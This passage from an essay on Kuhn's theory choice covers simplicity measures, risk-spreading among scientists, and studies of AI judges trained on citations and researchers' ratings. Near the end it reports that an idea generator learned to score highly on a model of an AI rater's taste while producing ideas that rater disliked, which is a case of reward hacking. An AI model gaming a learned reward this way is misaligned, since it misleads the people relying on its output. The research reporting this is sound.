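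In 2012 Scorzato thought this argument did not apply to grue, since anyone with a clock and a colour meter can measure grue. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (Scorzato 2025) extends the argument to grue, using an idea from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors. A direct measurement of a room's temperature can give 20 degrees, plus or minus 1, but it can't give "either 20 or 30, plus or minus 1". Suppose we look at a new green emerald around midnight on Goodman's date, with a clock that may be a second out. In ordinary terms the result is one colour and one short stretch of time, but in Goodman's terms it splits into two separate possibilities, because the stone is grue if midnight has not yet come and not grue if it has. A device that reported grue directly would have to be less precise, or the theory would need a new measurable quantity, which would make it longer.

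On this proposal, a theory's complexity is the length of its assumptions in the shortest formulation that keeps both its logic and the precision of its measurements. This rules out the worst tricks for making a theory look simple. Scorzato applies it to the joke conspiracy theory that the German city of Bielefeld does not exist. Its supporters must assume that people are generally honest, except those who say they have lived in Bielefeld. They could hide the exception by inventing a word for everybody else. But using that word throughout the social sciences would require every survey to ask people whether they had ever lived in Bielefeld, and no such records exist.

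Scorzato then claims that scientists need only two values, accuracy and conciseness. Scope becomes part of accuracy, because a theory that doesn't cover some phenomenon counts as very inaccurate there. Unification either widens the scope or shortens the assumptions. A theory that is consistent with related theories shares assumptions with them, which makes the whole body of science shorter. If a theory has been fruitful, its results already count as accuracy or in some other way.

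Even if all of this is right, it does not produce an objective function. In Scorzato's account, one theory beats another only if it dominates the other on these two values. The theories that no other theory beats form the "state of the art", and the choice among them depends on what people want to use them for. The line and the curve would both be in the state of the art, since the curve fits better and the line is shorter. Accuracy also has a separate dimension for each kind of phenomenon, which makes dominance rarer.

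### Fruitfulness and Copernicus

Fruitfulness is harder to reduce than Kuhn's other values, because it depends partly on what a theory will lead to later. Scorzato (2016), in *A simple model of scientific progress*, says that if an idea seems likely to lead to successful theories, we should wait until it has done so before we call it progress. This is a sensible rule for deciding what to believe, because a promising idea may never lead to a successful theory.

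Scientists also have to decide what to work on, and judging theories by accuracy and conciseness doesn't help with that. It would have given Kepler little reason to start on the sun-centred system. Almost all of a funding body's decisions are about what people should work on, so it needs an estimate of future fruitfulness, even a poor one, which accuracy and conciseness don't provide.

Scorzato does not discuss the choice between Copernicus and Ptolemy, but we can apply the two values to it. The systems hardly differ in accuracy, so the result depends on length. Copernicus did without some of Ptolemy's circles but contradicted the accepted physics, so a Copernican had to add an explanation of why things on a moving earth behave as if it were at rest, and also had to assume that the stars were very distant. It is unclear whether these additions were longer than Ptolemy's extra circles. Brahe's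 system needed neither addition and explained the planets' movements equally well, so it was probably the most concise of the three.

Accuracy and conciseness, like Salmon's use of Bayes' rule, seem to have favoured Brahe in 1600. This is not an objection to either method as a way of judging the evidence at the time. But Scorzato's model would probably have ruled out Copernicus's system just when Kepler was starting to improve it.

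Scorzato challenges critics to find a theory that the model rules out and scientists accept, or the reverse, and says that nobody has published one. Only cases with a broad scientific consensus count, so Copernicus's system in 1600 doesn't qualify. This restriction makes the model much easier to defend. Kuhn's claim was about the period before scientists agree, and a rule could match every settled case without determining what astronomers should have thought in 1600.

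Scorzato's explanation for those periods is that scientists disagree because complexity is hard to estimate, and that the estimates improve as evidence accumulates. One example in the 2016 paper is general relativity, which explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit before astronomers confirmed in 1919 that the sun bends starlight. Until then, Scorzato suggests, a physicist could still defend Newton's theory by attributing the oddity to some unknown effect, and it wasn't clear that the amended theory was more complex than Einstein's, though Einstein probably thought it was.

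Kuhn would have said that such physicists gave simplicity different weights or meant different things by it. On Scorzato's account, they were estimating the same quantity, and some of them were closer to the right answer. Only Scorzato's account makes one side mistaken, but this difference may matter less in practice. The quantity is the length of a theory's shortest possible formulation, which Scorzato admits may be impossible to compute. When two theories are close, Scorzato advises suspending judgment about which is simpler. The measure therefore works best against theories that scientists would reject without it, such as the Bielefeld conspiracy.

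### The No Free Lunch theorem

In *Machine Learning, Theory Choice, and Non-Epistemic Values*, Dotan draws a much more drastic conclusion from the No Free Lunch theorem in computer science. According to the theorem, all learning algorithms (procedures for getting from data to a general hypothesis) perform equally well when averaged over every possible set of data, and random guessing does just as well. Dotan infers that simplicity and the other usual criteria cannot make a theory more likely to be true unless we restrict the possible data. She concludes that moral, political or other practical values are essential to every choice between theories.

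The four balls from Carnap's inductive logic show how the theorem works. Suppose the first two are blue. Each of the other two can be blue or not, which leaves four possible arrangements. One person expects the third ball to be blue like the first two, and another expects it not to be. Each is right in two of the four arrangements, so neither method is better on average.

But the average gives every arrangement the same weight, which is the equal split that Carnap rejected. His favoured measure gives the same weight to each possible number of blue balls, which makes the third ball likely to be blue. Both weightings look neutral, but they contradict each other. We can only apply the theorem after choosing one description of the possibilities as the right one, and that choice is already an assumption about the world.

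Dotan also says that practical values remain essential even when we restrict the possible data, as scientists do in practice. She may be right, but that needs a separate argument, because the theorem no longer applies. The theorem does show that we cannot use a formula to learn from evidence without some assumption about the world. That assumption might be factual, for example that emeralds do not change colour with the calendar, and nothing in the mathematics makes it moral or political.

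### Whether to prefer simple theories at all

The preference for simpler theories is called Occam's razor. In 2025 the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg defended it with an argument from statistical learning theory, the mathematics of how well a rule learned from examples will do on new ones. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, quotes Sterkenburg's conclusion that the argument does not need to assume that the true hypothesis is simple.

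A learner who chooses from a small set of hypotheses can trust the results of testing them. If we test ten hypotheses on a thousand cases, a standard formula lets us be 95 percent confident that the measured error rate of every hypothesis is within about 5.5 percentage points of its true rate. With a million hypotheses, the margin grows to about 9.4 points, because some of them will do well by luck. With 10¹⁰⁰ hypotheses, it is 34 points, so a good result is very weak evidence of a low true error rate.

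This is a better argument than the claim that nature is simple, but it justifies a preference for small sets of hypotheses, and the hypotheses in a small set can be arbitrarily complicated. It also shows only that we will find out how good our hypotheses are. All ten may be bad, and then we need a larger set and have to accept a larger margin. How large a set to use depends on what we already know about the subject, so this argument doesn't give simplicity a fixed weight either.

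Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, finds the word "simplicity" vague and knows of no serious reason to think that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. He and Jeff Dominitz have pointed out that simple things combine into complex ones throughout nature and society, as molecules do in cells and people do in firms, and that understanding the parts is not enough to understand the whole.

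Manski also asks why scientists should choose a single hypothesis. The economist Milton Friedman wrote in 1953 that the choice between hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well must be partly arbitrary, but advised scientists to make it anyway. Manski would rather report what follows from all the hypotheses that remain credible. Suppose 80 percent of people answer a survey, and 60 percent of those who answer have a job. If we know nothing about the rest, the employment rate could be anywhere from 48 percent (if none of them work) to 68 percent (if they all do). Most researchers would assume that the people who didn't answer are employed at the same rate as those who did, and report 60 percent. Manski calls this unsupported precision "incredible certitude".

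For a government or a doctor this is often good advice. If the line and the curve both imply that a treatment is worth giving, the doctor doesn't need to know which is right. If they disagree, she has to weigh the harm of treating a patient unnecessarily against the harm of leaving an illness untreated. Manski thinks economists should handle such decisions with an explicit measure of social welfare. That measure is an objective function, but it scores policies instead of theories. Following the economist Paul Samuelson, he holds that society, not the researcher, should supply the values in it.

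Manski's approach still depends on a judgment about which hypotheses are credible. Infinitely many hypotheses fit any set of data, including ones like Goodman's grue hypothesis, and if we kept them all, the range of predictions would usually be too wide to use. For example, we would have to say that emeralds found next year may be green or blue. Scorzato would exclude the grue hypothesis for its length, and a Bayesian would give it a tiny prior. Manski relies on well-supported assumptions, so he would have to explain why the evidence supports "all emeralds are green" better than the grue hypothesis.

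## Disagreement among scientists and the return to agreement

Manski's advice to keep every credible hypothesis is hard for one scientist to follow, because it can take years to develop and test a single theory. A community can follow it more easily, since different people can work on different theories. Kuhn thought this was one benefit of disagreement among scientists.

### Spreading the risk

In the 1969 postscript, Kuhn says that most anomalies (results that do not fit the accepted theory) have ordinary explanations and that most new theories are wrong. Science would come to an end if all scientists treated every anomaly as a crisis or took up every new theory, but there would be few or no revolutions if nobody ever did. When scientists share values but no rule, they judge the same case differently, so a few take a risk on the new idea while the rest carry on with the old one. Kuhn suggested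 that this may be the community's way of "distributing risk". The philosopher Fred D'Agostino, in *Kuhn's Risk-Spreading Argument and the Organization of Scientific Communities* (2005), calls this one of Kuhn's most profound arguments and regrets its neglect.

The argument depends on the fact that nobody knows how good a theory is until people have worked on it, as Kepler's revision of the sun-centred system showed. If all astronomers in 1600 had worked only on the theory that one shared algorithm ranked first, they might well all have worked on Brahe's system.

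### Accepting a theory and working on it

In 1977 the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory, which means treating it as if it were true, from pursuing it, which means spending time developing and testing it. An astronomer could accept Brahe's system and still pursue Copernicus's as a gamble, without believing it.

Duerr and Fischer (2025) argue in *Rationally warranted promise* that Kuhn never clearly separated believing a theory from choosing to explore it. He wrote in 1962 that the first supporters of a new paradigm must choose it on "faith", which shocked his critics. Faith is a bad reason to believe a theory, but people need much less evidence to spend a year exploring one.

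Duerr and Fischer treat pursuit as an investment, in which scientists compare what they expect to learn with what the work will require. Some projects are informative whatever the result. Physicists expected to learn a great deal from the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's largest particle accelerator, whether it found the Higgs boson or ruled it out. Laudan had proposed the simpler test of pursuing whichever theory is currently solving problems fastest. By that test, general relativity was not worth pursuing between about 1925 and 1955, when it made little progress. But progress may have been slow because so few physicists were working on it, and the theory revived in the later 1950s.

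They call their own proposal the "virtue-economic account". The benefit of pursuing an idea is the prospect that it will turn out to have virtues much like those Kuhn listed, such as accuracy, unifying power and fertility. The drawback is the mental effort required, which they also estimate from the idea's virtues. A simple idea is easier to work with, and an idea that fits established science lets researchers borrow existing tools. Simplicity can therefore count both as a benefit and as a way to reduce effort.

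Rather than add these up, Duerr and Fischer want a knowledgeable and impartial evaluator to give each virtue a weight, then adjust the weights until they fit her judgments about theories she admires and her general views about science. They expect most evaluators to end up with similar weights, but accept that they can rationally disagree.

This gives scientists a way to argue about weights, something Kuhn hardly provided. However, nearly all the admired theories, such as special relativity and modern evolutionary biology, won acceptance, so weights adjusted to match them may undervalue kinds of ideas that nobody has yet tried hard enough to make successful.

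The philosopher Martin King (2025), in *Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models*, describes particle physics as a field in which the usual virtues have become poor guides. Since the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012, the Large Hadron Collider has produced no significant evidence for any theory beyond the Standard Model, and a proposed successor would not reach its highest energies until the mid-2070s. Many physicists now work on models that are complicated, ad hoc and narrow in scope, either because the ideas are radically new or because existing equipment can test them soon.

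King argues that pursuit is not just acceptance with a lower threshold. If it were, scientists would always work on the best-established theory. He also doubts the usefulness of the philosopher Rune Nyrup's proposal to calculate which hypothesis to pursue from a weighted sum of expected gains. Nobody has real numbers to put into the sum, and it has no separate terms for novelty and ease of testing.

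We could add those terms, but their weights would depend on the available equipment. A physicist who expected a more powerful collider next year would have less reason to prefer models she can test today. A funding body's formula for particle physics would therefore need new weights whenever the experimental situation changed.

### How many people should work on each theory

Kuhn did not say how many scientists should gamble. In 1990, the philosopher Philip Kitcher made the question precise by treating a community's chance of success as a function of how its members divide their work.

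Suppose ten scientists can attack a problem in two ways. If *n* of them work on approach 1, it succeeds with probability 0.8(1 − 0.5ⁿ). If *n* work on approach 2, it succeeds with probability 0.4(1 − 0.5ⁿ). Approach 1 is always twice as promising for the same number of people, but on both approaches each extra person adds half as much as the one before. If the approaches succeed or fail independently, the probability that at least one succeeds is

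1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two probabilities of success.

| People on approach 1 | People on approach 2 | *p*₁ | *p*₂ | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.799 | 0 | 0.799 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.798 | 0.200 | 0.839 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.794 | 0.350 | 0.866 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.788 | 0.375 | 0.867 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.775 | 0.388 | 0.862 |

If all ten choose the better approach, they succeed with probability 0.80. A split of seven and three raises this to 0.87, and a split of six and four is very slightly better. The tenth person on approach 1 adds less than a tenth of a percentage point. Working alone on approach 2, the same person would have a one in five chance of solving the problem. That would help in the fifth of cases where approach 1 fails, so the community would gain about four percentage points.

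Kitcher noticed that scientists who want only to work on an approach that succeeds will not divide themselves this way, since each has a reason to join approach 1. Suppose instead that they want prizes, and that each successful approach earns a prize of the same size, split equally among everyone who worked on it. With all ten on approach 1, each can expect 0.08 of a prize, while someone who moved alone to approach 2 could expect 0.2. People keep moving until seven are on approach 1 and three on approach 2, with expected shares of 0.113 and 0.117. Anyone who switched after that would do worse. Kitcher concluded that scientists who want fame may divide their labour better than scientists who want only the truth.

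Kuhn's scientists would instead divide because some of them care more about the virtues of one approach. They wouldn't need to know the probabilities, but nothing guarantees a good split. The community would get 0.84 if nine out of ten had weights that favoured approach 1, and 0.80 if their weights were all alike.

The benefit also depends on the two approaches being independent. If approach 2 could succeed only when approach 1 did, perhaps because both relied on the same doubtful assumption, the split of seven and three would succeed with probability 0.79, slightly less than if all ten had stayed together.

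### Temporary diversity

Scientists who all want the same thing can still spread their risks if their evidence differs. The philosopher Kevin Zollman showed this with simulated scientists choosing between two treatments. Each uses the treatment that currently looks better and learns from the results. An early run of bad luck can persuade everyone to give up the better treatment, and then nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake.

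In a simple version, an old treatment cures half of patients and a new one cures 60 percent. Three groups each try the new treatment on ten patients, and a group abandons it if fewer than half of the patients it knows about recover. If the groups share their results, there is about a 10 percent chance that fewer than 15 of the 30 patients recover and all three groups give up. If they don't share results, each group has about a 17 percent chance of giving up, but the chance that all three do is about 0.5 percent. Any group that continues can later show the others that they were wrong to give up.

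Isolation can harm patients. There is a 42 percent chance that at least one isolated group gives up the better treatment and doesn't return to it until it hears from the others. Similarly, Zollman's less connected communities were more likely to settle on the right treatment but took longer.

In a 2010 paper, Zollman used stomach ulcers as an example. In 1954 an American doctor, Eddy Palmer, examined tissue from more than a thousand patients and reported no bacteria, and most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and eventually won a Nobel Prize. Zollman found that simulated scientists with strong initial opinions could also keep an unpopular idea from being abandoned. But the diversity of opinion has to be temporary, and simulated scientists who held strong opinions and also heard little from one another tended to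 go on disagreeing for too long.

Later work narrowed the result. In 2017 Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor found that limiting communication helps only when the problem is hard, with few scientists, small experiments and treatments that are almost equally good. Otherwise, a well-connected community is about as reliable and reaches its answer sooner. Daniel Frey and Dunja Šešelja changed some of Zollman's assumptions about how scientists judge theories and interact, and got very different results under different conditions. These models don't justify telling scientists to stop reading each other's papers. Scientists may still give up on an idea too early, but they can also reduce that risk by continuing to fund a few tests of ideas that look unpromising.

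### How agreement returns

Zollman's scientists eventually agree because they share a goal and see enough of the same evidence. Kuhn's scientists weight the criteria differently, so it is less clear why they should ever agree. Schindler calls this the problem of convergence. Kuhn replies that different algorithms can give the same answer, but this does not explain why they would come to do so.

Paul Hoyningen-Huene, a philosopher who wrote a detailed study of Kuhn, answered in 1992 that arguments for one theory pile up until "everybody makes the same choice", whatever their values. Schindler objects that people who disagree today about how to weight the values might go on disagreeing. He also points out that arguments pile up for a theory because people have already switched to it and are working on it. If they had stayed with the rival theory, they might have found as many arguments for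 it.

Schindler proposes that scientists converge when one theory is better than its rivals on every criterion, because the different weights they give the criteria then don't affect the choice. He considers the objection that this is trivial because it only repeats Arrow's condition that a theory ahead on every criterion must win. He replies that Arrow's condition, as Okasha uses it, concerns criteria and not scientists, whereas his proposal explains how people with very different preferences can agree. He is right, but the agreement follows directly from the assumption that every scientist prefers a theory with higher scores.

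It is harder to say how often such theories appear. Schindler takes an example from Kuhn, Benjamin Franklin's theory of electricity, which replaced two electrical fluids with one. Schindler says it accounted for all the known phenomena. But as Kuhn knew, Franklin could not explain why two negatively charged bodies repel each other, since on his theory both were merely short of the fluid.

Agreement does not require a theory to be best on everything. Suppose theory B is ahead of theory A by *s* on simplicity and behind by *a* on accuracy. A scientist who gives accuracy a weight of *w* prefers B if

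*a* < *s*(1 − *w*)/*w*.

Let *s* be 0.5, as in the earlier example. If nobody in the community sets *w* above 0.8, everyone will choose B once its deficit in accuracy falls below 0.125. If one member sets *w* at 0.95, the deficit must fall below about 0.026. If someone cares about accuracy alone, B must become more accurate than A before everyone chooses it, which is Schindler's case.

Hoyningen-Huene's answer therefore works if the weights within a community stay within limits. Schindler's own survey gives some reason to think they do, since three groups of researchers ranked the virtues in much the same order. A few people with extreme weights may hold out against the new theory, as Priestley perhaps did.

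Schindler's point about work is more serious, and it also applies to his own proposal. A theory can become the best on every criterion because everybody worked on it and neglected its rivals. A community's agreement is better evidence of the winning theory's merits if its members had divided their labour among the rival theories.

Some philosophers avoid the problem by reading Kuhn's theory choice as a choice of which theory to pursue, since scientists can pursue different theories indefinitely. Schindler replies that this changes the subject, because a paradigm is something a community accepts, so pursuit must eventually end in acceptance.

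### When everyone has the same objective

In Kitcher's example, ten researchers who each choose the approach with the best chance of success will all choose approach 1. Ten copies of one AI system with the same objective and information would also tend to choose the same approach. They would share any mistake in their estimates of the chances. The research ideas people get from AI systems also often resemble one another. *AI for Science Needs Scientific Alignment* (Thais, Trotta and colleagues, 2026) warns that scientific methods will become less diverse as the same models and benchmarks spread across fields.

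The largest study of whether AI narrows research is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026). It examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The researchers trained a language model to identify, from titles and abstracts, which papers used AI, and checked its results against experts' labels. The model identified 310,957 papers, 0.75 percent of the total.

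Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it became research project leaders 1.37 years earlier.

To measure breadth, the researchers turned each paper's title and abstract into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar topics lie close together. They drew samples of papers and measured the distance from each sample's centre to its farthest paper. The median distance was 4.63 percent smaller for AI papers. The gap appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70 percent of over 200 subfields.

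Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22 percent less likely to cite each other than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. In a preprint of the study, Hao and colleagues compare this to people who all climb the same popular mountain by the same route and never look for a higher mountain.

The best explanation the researchers found for the narrowing was the availability of data. AI is easiest to use where data are plentiful, so scientists who use it concentrate on those areas, and questions where data are scarce, such as the origins of natural phenomena, may get less attention. The narrowing was not closely related to which topics were already popular or well funded. It also does not seem to come from the work each paper leads to, because the papers that cited a given AI paper covered a slightly wider range of topics than those that cited a non-AI paper.

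These results don't show that science as a whole has become narrower. The 4.63 percent is a difference between samples of AI papers and samples of other papers. AI has narrowed science only if the scientists who use it would otherwise have worked on something more unusual, and Hao and colleagues say they can't fully establish causes. Papers that share any method may be more alike than papers in general, and abstracts that all mention neural networks will look similar partly for that reason. A comparison with papers that share a different method, such as electron microscopy, would help show how much of the gap is specific to AI. Most of the AI in the study was older machine learning, so the evidence about today's systems is preliminary.

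Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found a change in the opposite direction. In July 2021 the AI system AlphaFold gave biologists predicted structures for hundreds of thousands of proteins. Basic research on proteins with no previously known structure then rose by 15 to 40 percent relative to research on proteins that already had one. This fits the explanation by data, since AlphaFold supplied information about proteins on which biologists had little. Early drug development showed no sign yet of moving towards these proteins.

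*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports that papers using AI tend to be more novel and more cited, though this depends on how the researchers use it. This could be true even if AI narrows research overall, because a hundred papers can each differ from everything published before and still closely resemble one another.

A single objective doesn't have to produce this crowding. If a funding body scores each scientist's plan separately by its chance of success, all ten plans in Kitcher's example will be for approach 1. If it scores the whole division of labour by the chance that at least one approach succeeds, the split of six and four scores best. It could also reward each person by how much they add to that chance, so the tenth person on approach 1 would earn almost nothing. But the funding body would have to estimate the probabilities first. If it wrongly thought approach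 2 was hopeless, it would send all ten people to approach 1, whereas if the scientists had chosen for themselves, a few might have disagreed and worked on approach 2.

Another way to encourage variety is to reward unexpected results. The University of Chicago's *The Thrill of Surprise*, a project page for the study by Hao and colleagues, calls for AI systems "tuned to surprise" that gather new kinds of observation. A research system that maximised only surprise might keep studying a broken instrument because its readings are unpredictable. Its designers would also have to reward learning and decide how much weight to give it relative to surprise.

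## AI systems trained on judgments of good research

Designers who don't want to choose weights themselves can try to learn them from scientists. This could work if Kuhn was right that scientists pick up their values from examples, since machine learning models also learn from examples. A model trained on enough pairs of papers, with the better one marked, might learn to rank new papers as scientists would, even if nobody lists the criteria. The designers still have to decide who or what marks the better paper.

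### Learning from citations

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose research ideas with the potential for long-term impact. They measure a paper's impact by the number of citations it is expected to receive over time.

They started with 2.1 million papers posted up to 2024 on arXiv, a site where researchers share their papers. Older papers have had longer to collect citations, and some fields cite more than others, so they compared papers only with others from the same field and period. They kept the 720,341 pairs in which one paper had clearly more citations.

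The judge is a language model that receives the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers, writes out some reasoning and picks one. During training it gets a reward of 1 if it picks the paper with more citations and 0 otherwise. In tests, the judge sees each pair in both orders and has to be right both times, so random guessing would score 25 percent. The table gives the results for the best judge, which started from an open model called Qwen3-30B.

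| Test pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 pairs from the same years as the training data, by citations | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| 904 pairs of papers from 2025, by citations | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| 611 pairs of conference papers, by peer reviewers' scores | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| 599 pairs, by attention online | 78.1% | 86.3% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.4, without this training, scored 81.6 percent on the 1,000 pairs. The training therefore made an open model only slightly better than a strong general one at this task. *TastyBench* (2025), an earlier test, had found leading models quite bad at predicting how quickly papers collect citations, which it used as its measure of taste.

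Some of the skill carries over between fields. A version trained only on computer science papers rose from 64.4 to 70.9 percent in physics and from 79.9 to 83.3 percent in mathematics. Training on all fields brought these scores to 81.2 and 89.7 percent, so computer science papers alone produced a little over a third of the improvement in each field. The judge also gained 8 to 12 points on pairs matched for author and institution, or for topic, so it can't have learned only to recognise famous laboratories and fashionable subjects.

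Tong and colleagues then used a smaller judge to train a second model that proposes ideas. This generator reads a well-cited paper from 2025 and writes several possible follow-up projects. The judge compares each idea with all the others, and an idea's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. With eight ideas, for example, one that beat six of the other seven would get a reward of 6/7.

On papers from late 2025, a panel of three other AI models preferred the trained generator's ideas to the untrained one's 83 percent of the time. But when the researchers repeated the training with a judge that had not been trained on citations, the panel still preferred the trained generator's ideas 70.5 percent of the time, so most of its lead came from training with a judge of any kind. No person rated the ideas or carried them out, which Tong and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

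### What citations leave out

Researchers cite a paper when they use it, build on it or argue with it, so being cited is close to what Kuhn called fruitfulness. An AI judge trained on citations gives a funding body a forecast of fruitfulness, which Scorzato's two values did not.

It does much less well with Kuhn's other values. The judge reads only titles and abstracts, so it can't check whether a paper's claims agree with its data. If two abstracts report the same striking result and one of the experiments was faulty, the text may not show it. Citation counts don't reliably reflect consistency with accepted theory, since a paper that contradicts the accepted view may be cited by many people trying to refute it. Simplicity and scope probably count indirectly, because a method that is easy to use or applies to many problems has more potential users, though popular software can have many users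 without explaining anything.

In one example, the judge correctly picked a paper on a method for training AI models over one on generating training data. Its reasons included the lasting interest of such methods and "citation momentum". These are sensible reasons for predicting citations, but they have no bearing on whether either paper is right.

The philosopher Donal Khosrowi makes a more general objection in *Automating Pursuitworthiness*: whatever a system learns to predict will be correlated with funding, visibility and personal connections as well as with the quality people care about, so a system that predicts well has to take all of these into account. Matching papers by author and institution removes part of the problem, though Tong and colleagues accept that it can't remove every bias. They also point out that some important papers receive few citations at first. A judge trained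 on citations from the 1930s and 1940s might well have rated general relativity as not worth pursuing.

A judge trained only on citations picked the paper that peer reviewers preferred in 88.5 percent of pairs, even though the reviewers had read whole papers. This counts in favour of citations, which evidently reflect some of the same qualities as reviewers' scores. Neither test shows how much of a paper's accuracy the judge would give up for a more popular topic, because the weight it gives each quality is spread over billions of internal numbers and nobody has written those weights down.

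### Models of one researcher's taste

A citation count adds up many people's choices, so it hides any differences between those people. If Kuhn was right that individual scientists weight values differently, a model fitted to one researcher should predict her choices better than a model shared by everybody. Two papers from late 2026 describe training personal models.

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, asked seven researchers in quantum algorithms to choose between pairs of research proposals. The paper's system scores each proposal from 0 to 3 on six criteria: generality, novelty, importance, parsimony, depth and algorithmic complexity. A shared model compares two proposals by a weighted sum of the differences in their scores, much like V(*T*), and adds some rules for particular circumstances. The team fitted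 this model to the majority verdicts of three AI systems that had seen how the projects turned out, so it contained no information about the seven researchers.

To make the model personal, they adjusted the weights to fit 15 choices by one researcher, added personal rules where the errors formed a pattern, and tested the result on ten more choices by the same person. They did the same for 100 simulated researchers, half based on real publication records and half built to trade off the criteria in different ways. The scores below are the share of choices predicted correctly in both orders, with more weight on those the researcher felt sure about.

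| Model | Seven real researchers | Simulated from publications | Simulated with set trade-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 0.680 | 0.537 | 0.592 |
| Personal weights | 0.679 | 0.573 | 0.606 |
| Personal weights and rules | 0.693 | 0.588 | 0.593 |

For the real researchers, the full personal model was better by 0.013, or about one of the 70 test choices. Personal weights alone didn't help at all. This is only weak evidence against Kuhn, because the method would probably struggle to find different weights even where they exist. The simulated researchers in the last column differ in their trade-offs by construction, and adjusting the weights raised the score by only 0.014. Fifteen choices are probably too few to estimate six weights.

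The choice of shared model mattered more. When Fan and colleagues personalised the citation-trained judge of Tong and colleagues in the same way, the score was 0.644 instead of 0.693.

An average can also hide sharp disagreements. Two of the seven researchers judged the same ten pairs and disagreed on five. A shared model has to be wrong about one researcher on each of those five. Over all 20 choices, the shared model predicted 11 correctly, personal weights predicted 10, and personal weights with rules predicted 14. Fan and colleagues picked this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such disagreements are.

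It also doesn't show that the two researchers weighted the criteria differently, because the scores came from an AI system rather than from them. If one of them thought a proposal was less novel than its score indicated, this could appear in the model as a lower weight on novelty. Kuhn's two difficulties, ambiguity and weighting, are therefore hard to separate in such data.

*TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used fewer raters and many more ratings. Two PhD researchers each rated the same 2,000 AI-generated ideas, five for each of 400 research requests. The team trained a separate model on each researcher's ratings, then tested both models on requests not used in training. The table shows how often each model put two ideas in the right order. Guessing would be right about 50 percent of the time.

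| Whose ratings the model had to predict | Trained on that person's ratings | Trained on the other person's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| PhD 1 | 76.6% | 74.7% |
| PhD 2 | 80.0% | 74.6% |

The personal model was better by 1.9 points for one researcher and 5.3 for the other. Most of what helped predict one person's ratings also helped predict the other's. Models trained on ratings by three AI systems did worse, at 46 to 67 percent, though they also received different information. Gu and colleagues did not train a model on both people's ratings together. Such a model would have had twice as much data, so it might have closed some of the gap.

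Both papers fit Kuhn's picture, in which scientists' judgments depend partly on shared values and partly on the individual. In both, the individual part is small on average. The two papers had nine human raters in total, so they are weak evidence about scientists in general. They also concern what to work on, whereas Kuhn wrote mostly about which theory to accept.

Gu and colleagues then used the personal models as rewards for an idea generator, but found that a model of someone's taste was not enough. The reward was the taste score minus penalties for weaknesses in faithfulness to earlier work, novelty, feasibility, significance and coherence, and for bad formatting and excessive length. They also trained a generator without the five quality penalties, using a model of the taste of GPT-5.6 Terra, an AI system standing in for a researcher. Terra preferred ideas from the generator trained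 with all the penalties in 69 of 76 comparisons. The other generator had learned to score well on the model of Terra's taste without producing ideas that Terra liked.

The designers still ended up with a weighted sum. Each of the five quality penalties runs from 0 to 1, and all five count equally, a weighting that was not learned from scientists' judgments.

The two PhD researchers preferred their own generator's ideas to those of GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, in 19 and 17 of 30 comparisons. Choosing by coin toss would favor the generator in 17 or more of 30 comparisons about 29 percent of the time.

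### What scientists want from an idea

The largest study of scientists' judgments is Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*. They took 121,640 recent papers in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, had 26 AI models propose hypotheses about the problem each paper addressed, and sent each paper's authors five of them. These scientists rated each hypothesis for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and said how willing they would be to adopt it. The study received 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists.

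These ratings come close to measuring the weights that Kuhn wrote about. Among hypotheses rated by the same scientist, an extra point of probability was associated with a 0.31-point increase in willingness to adopt the hypothesis, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. On average, probability therefore had about two and a half times the weight of novelty. Probability counted for somewhat more in biology and medicine than in social science, which shows that weights do vary between subjects and may support Norton's view that they should. These are averages over many people, so they don't show how much scientists within a field differ.

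Some influences on the scientists' choices were not criteria. Scientists preferred hypotheses that resembled their own, even when the analysis controlled for their ratings. Senior scientists rated the quality of the ideas much as their junior colleagues did but were less willing to adopt them. Kuhn had listed career length among the things that affect theory choice. A model trained on willingness to adopt would learn these influences along with the criteria, and its designers would have to decide which of these influences to remove.

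Bao and colleagues also tested whether AI models could stand in for the scientists. They gave three models from 2025 the same instructions and rating scale. No model's ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any criterion, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The models gave nearly everything a mark slightly above the middle of the scale.

Training on the ratings helped, and a fairly small model could then pick which of two hypotheses a biologist had rated higher 69 percent of the time for novelty, 67 percent for probability and 62 percent for feasibility. For comparison, the team found that among 26,731 conference submissions, two peer reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better 61 percent of the time. The model scored higher, but on a different task, since it ranked short hypotheses and the reviewers ranked full papers.

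### Disagreement among the experts

The low agreement between reviewers is a problem for training or testing a judge, because there may be no correct answer to learn. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tried to find cases that do have one. They asked ten AI safety researchers to rate 135 proposals, all written by an AI model, from 1 to 5. Four researchers rated each proposal, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

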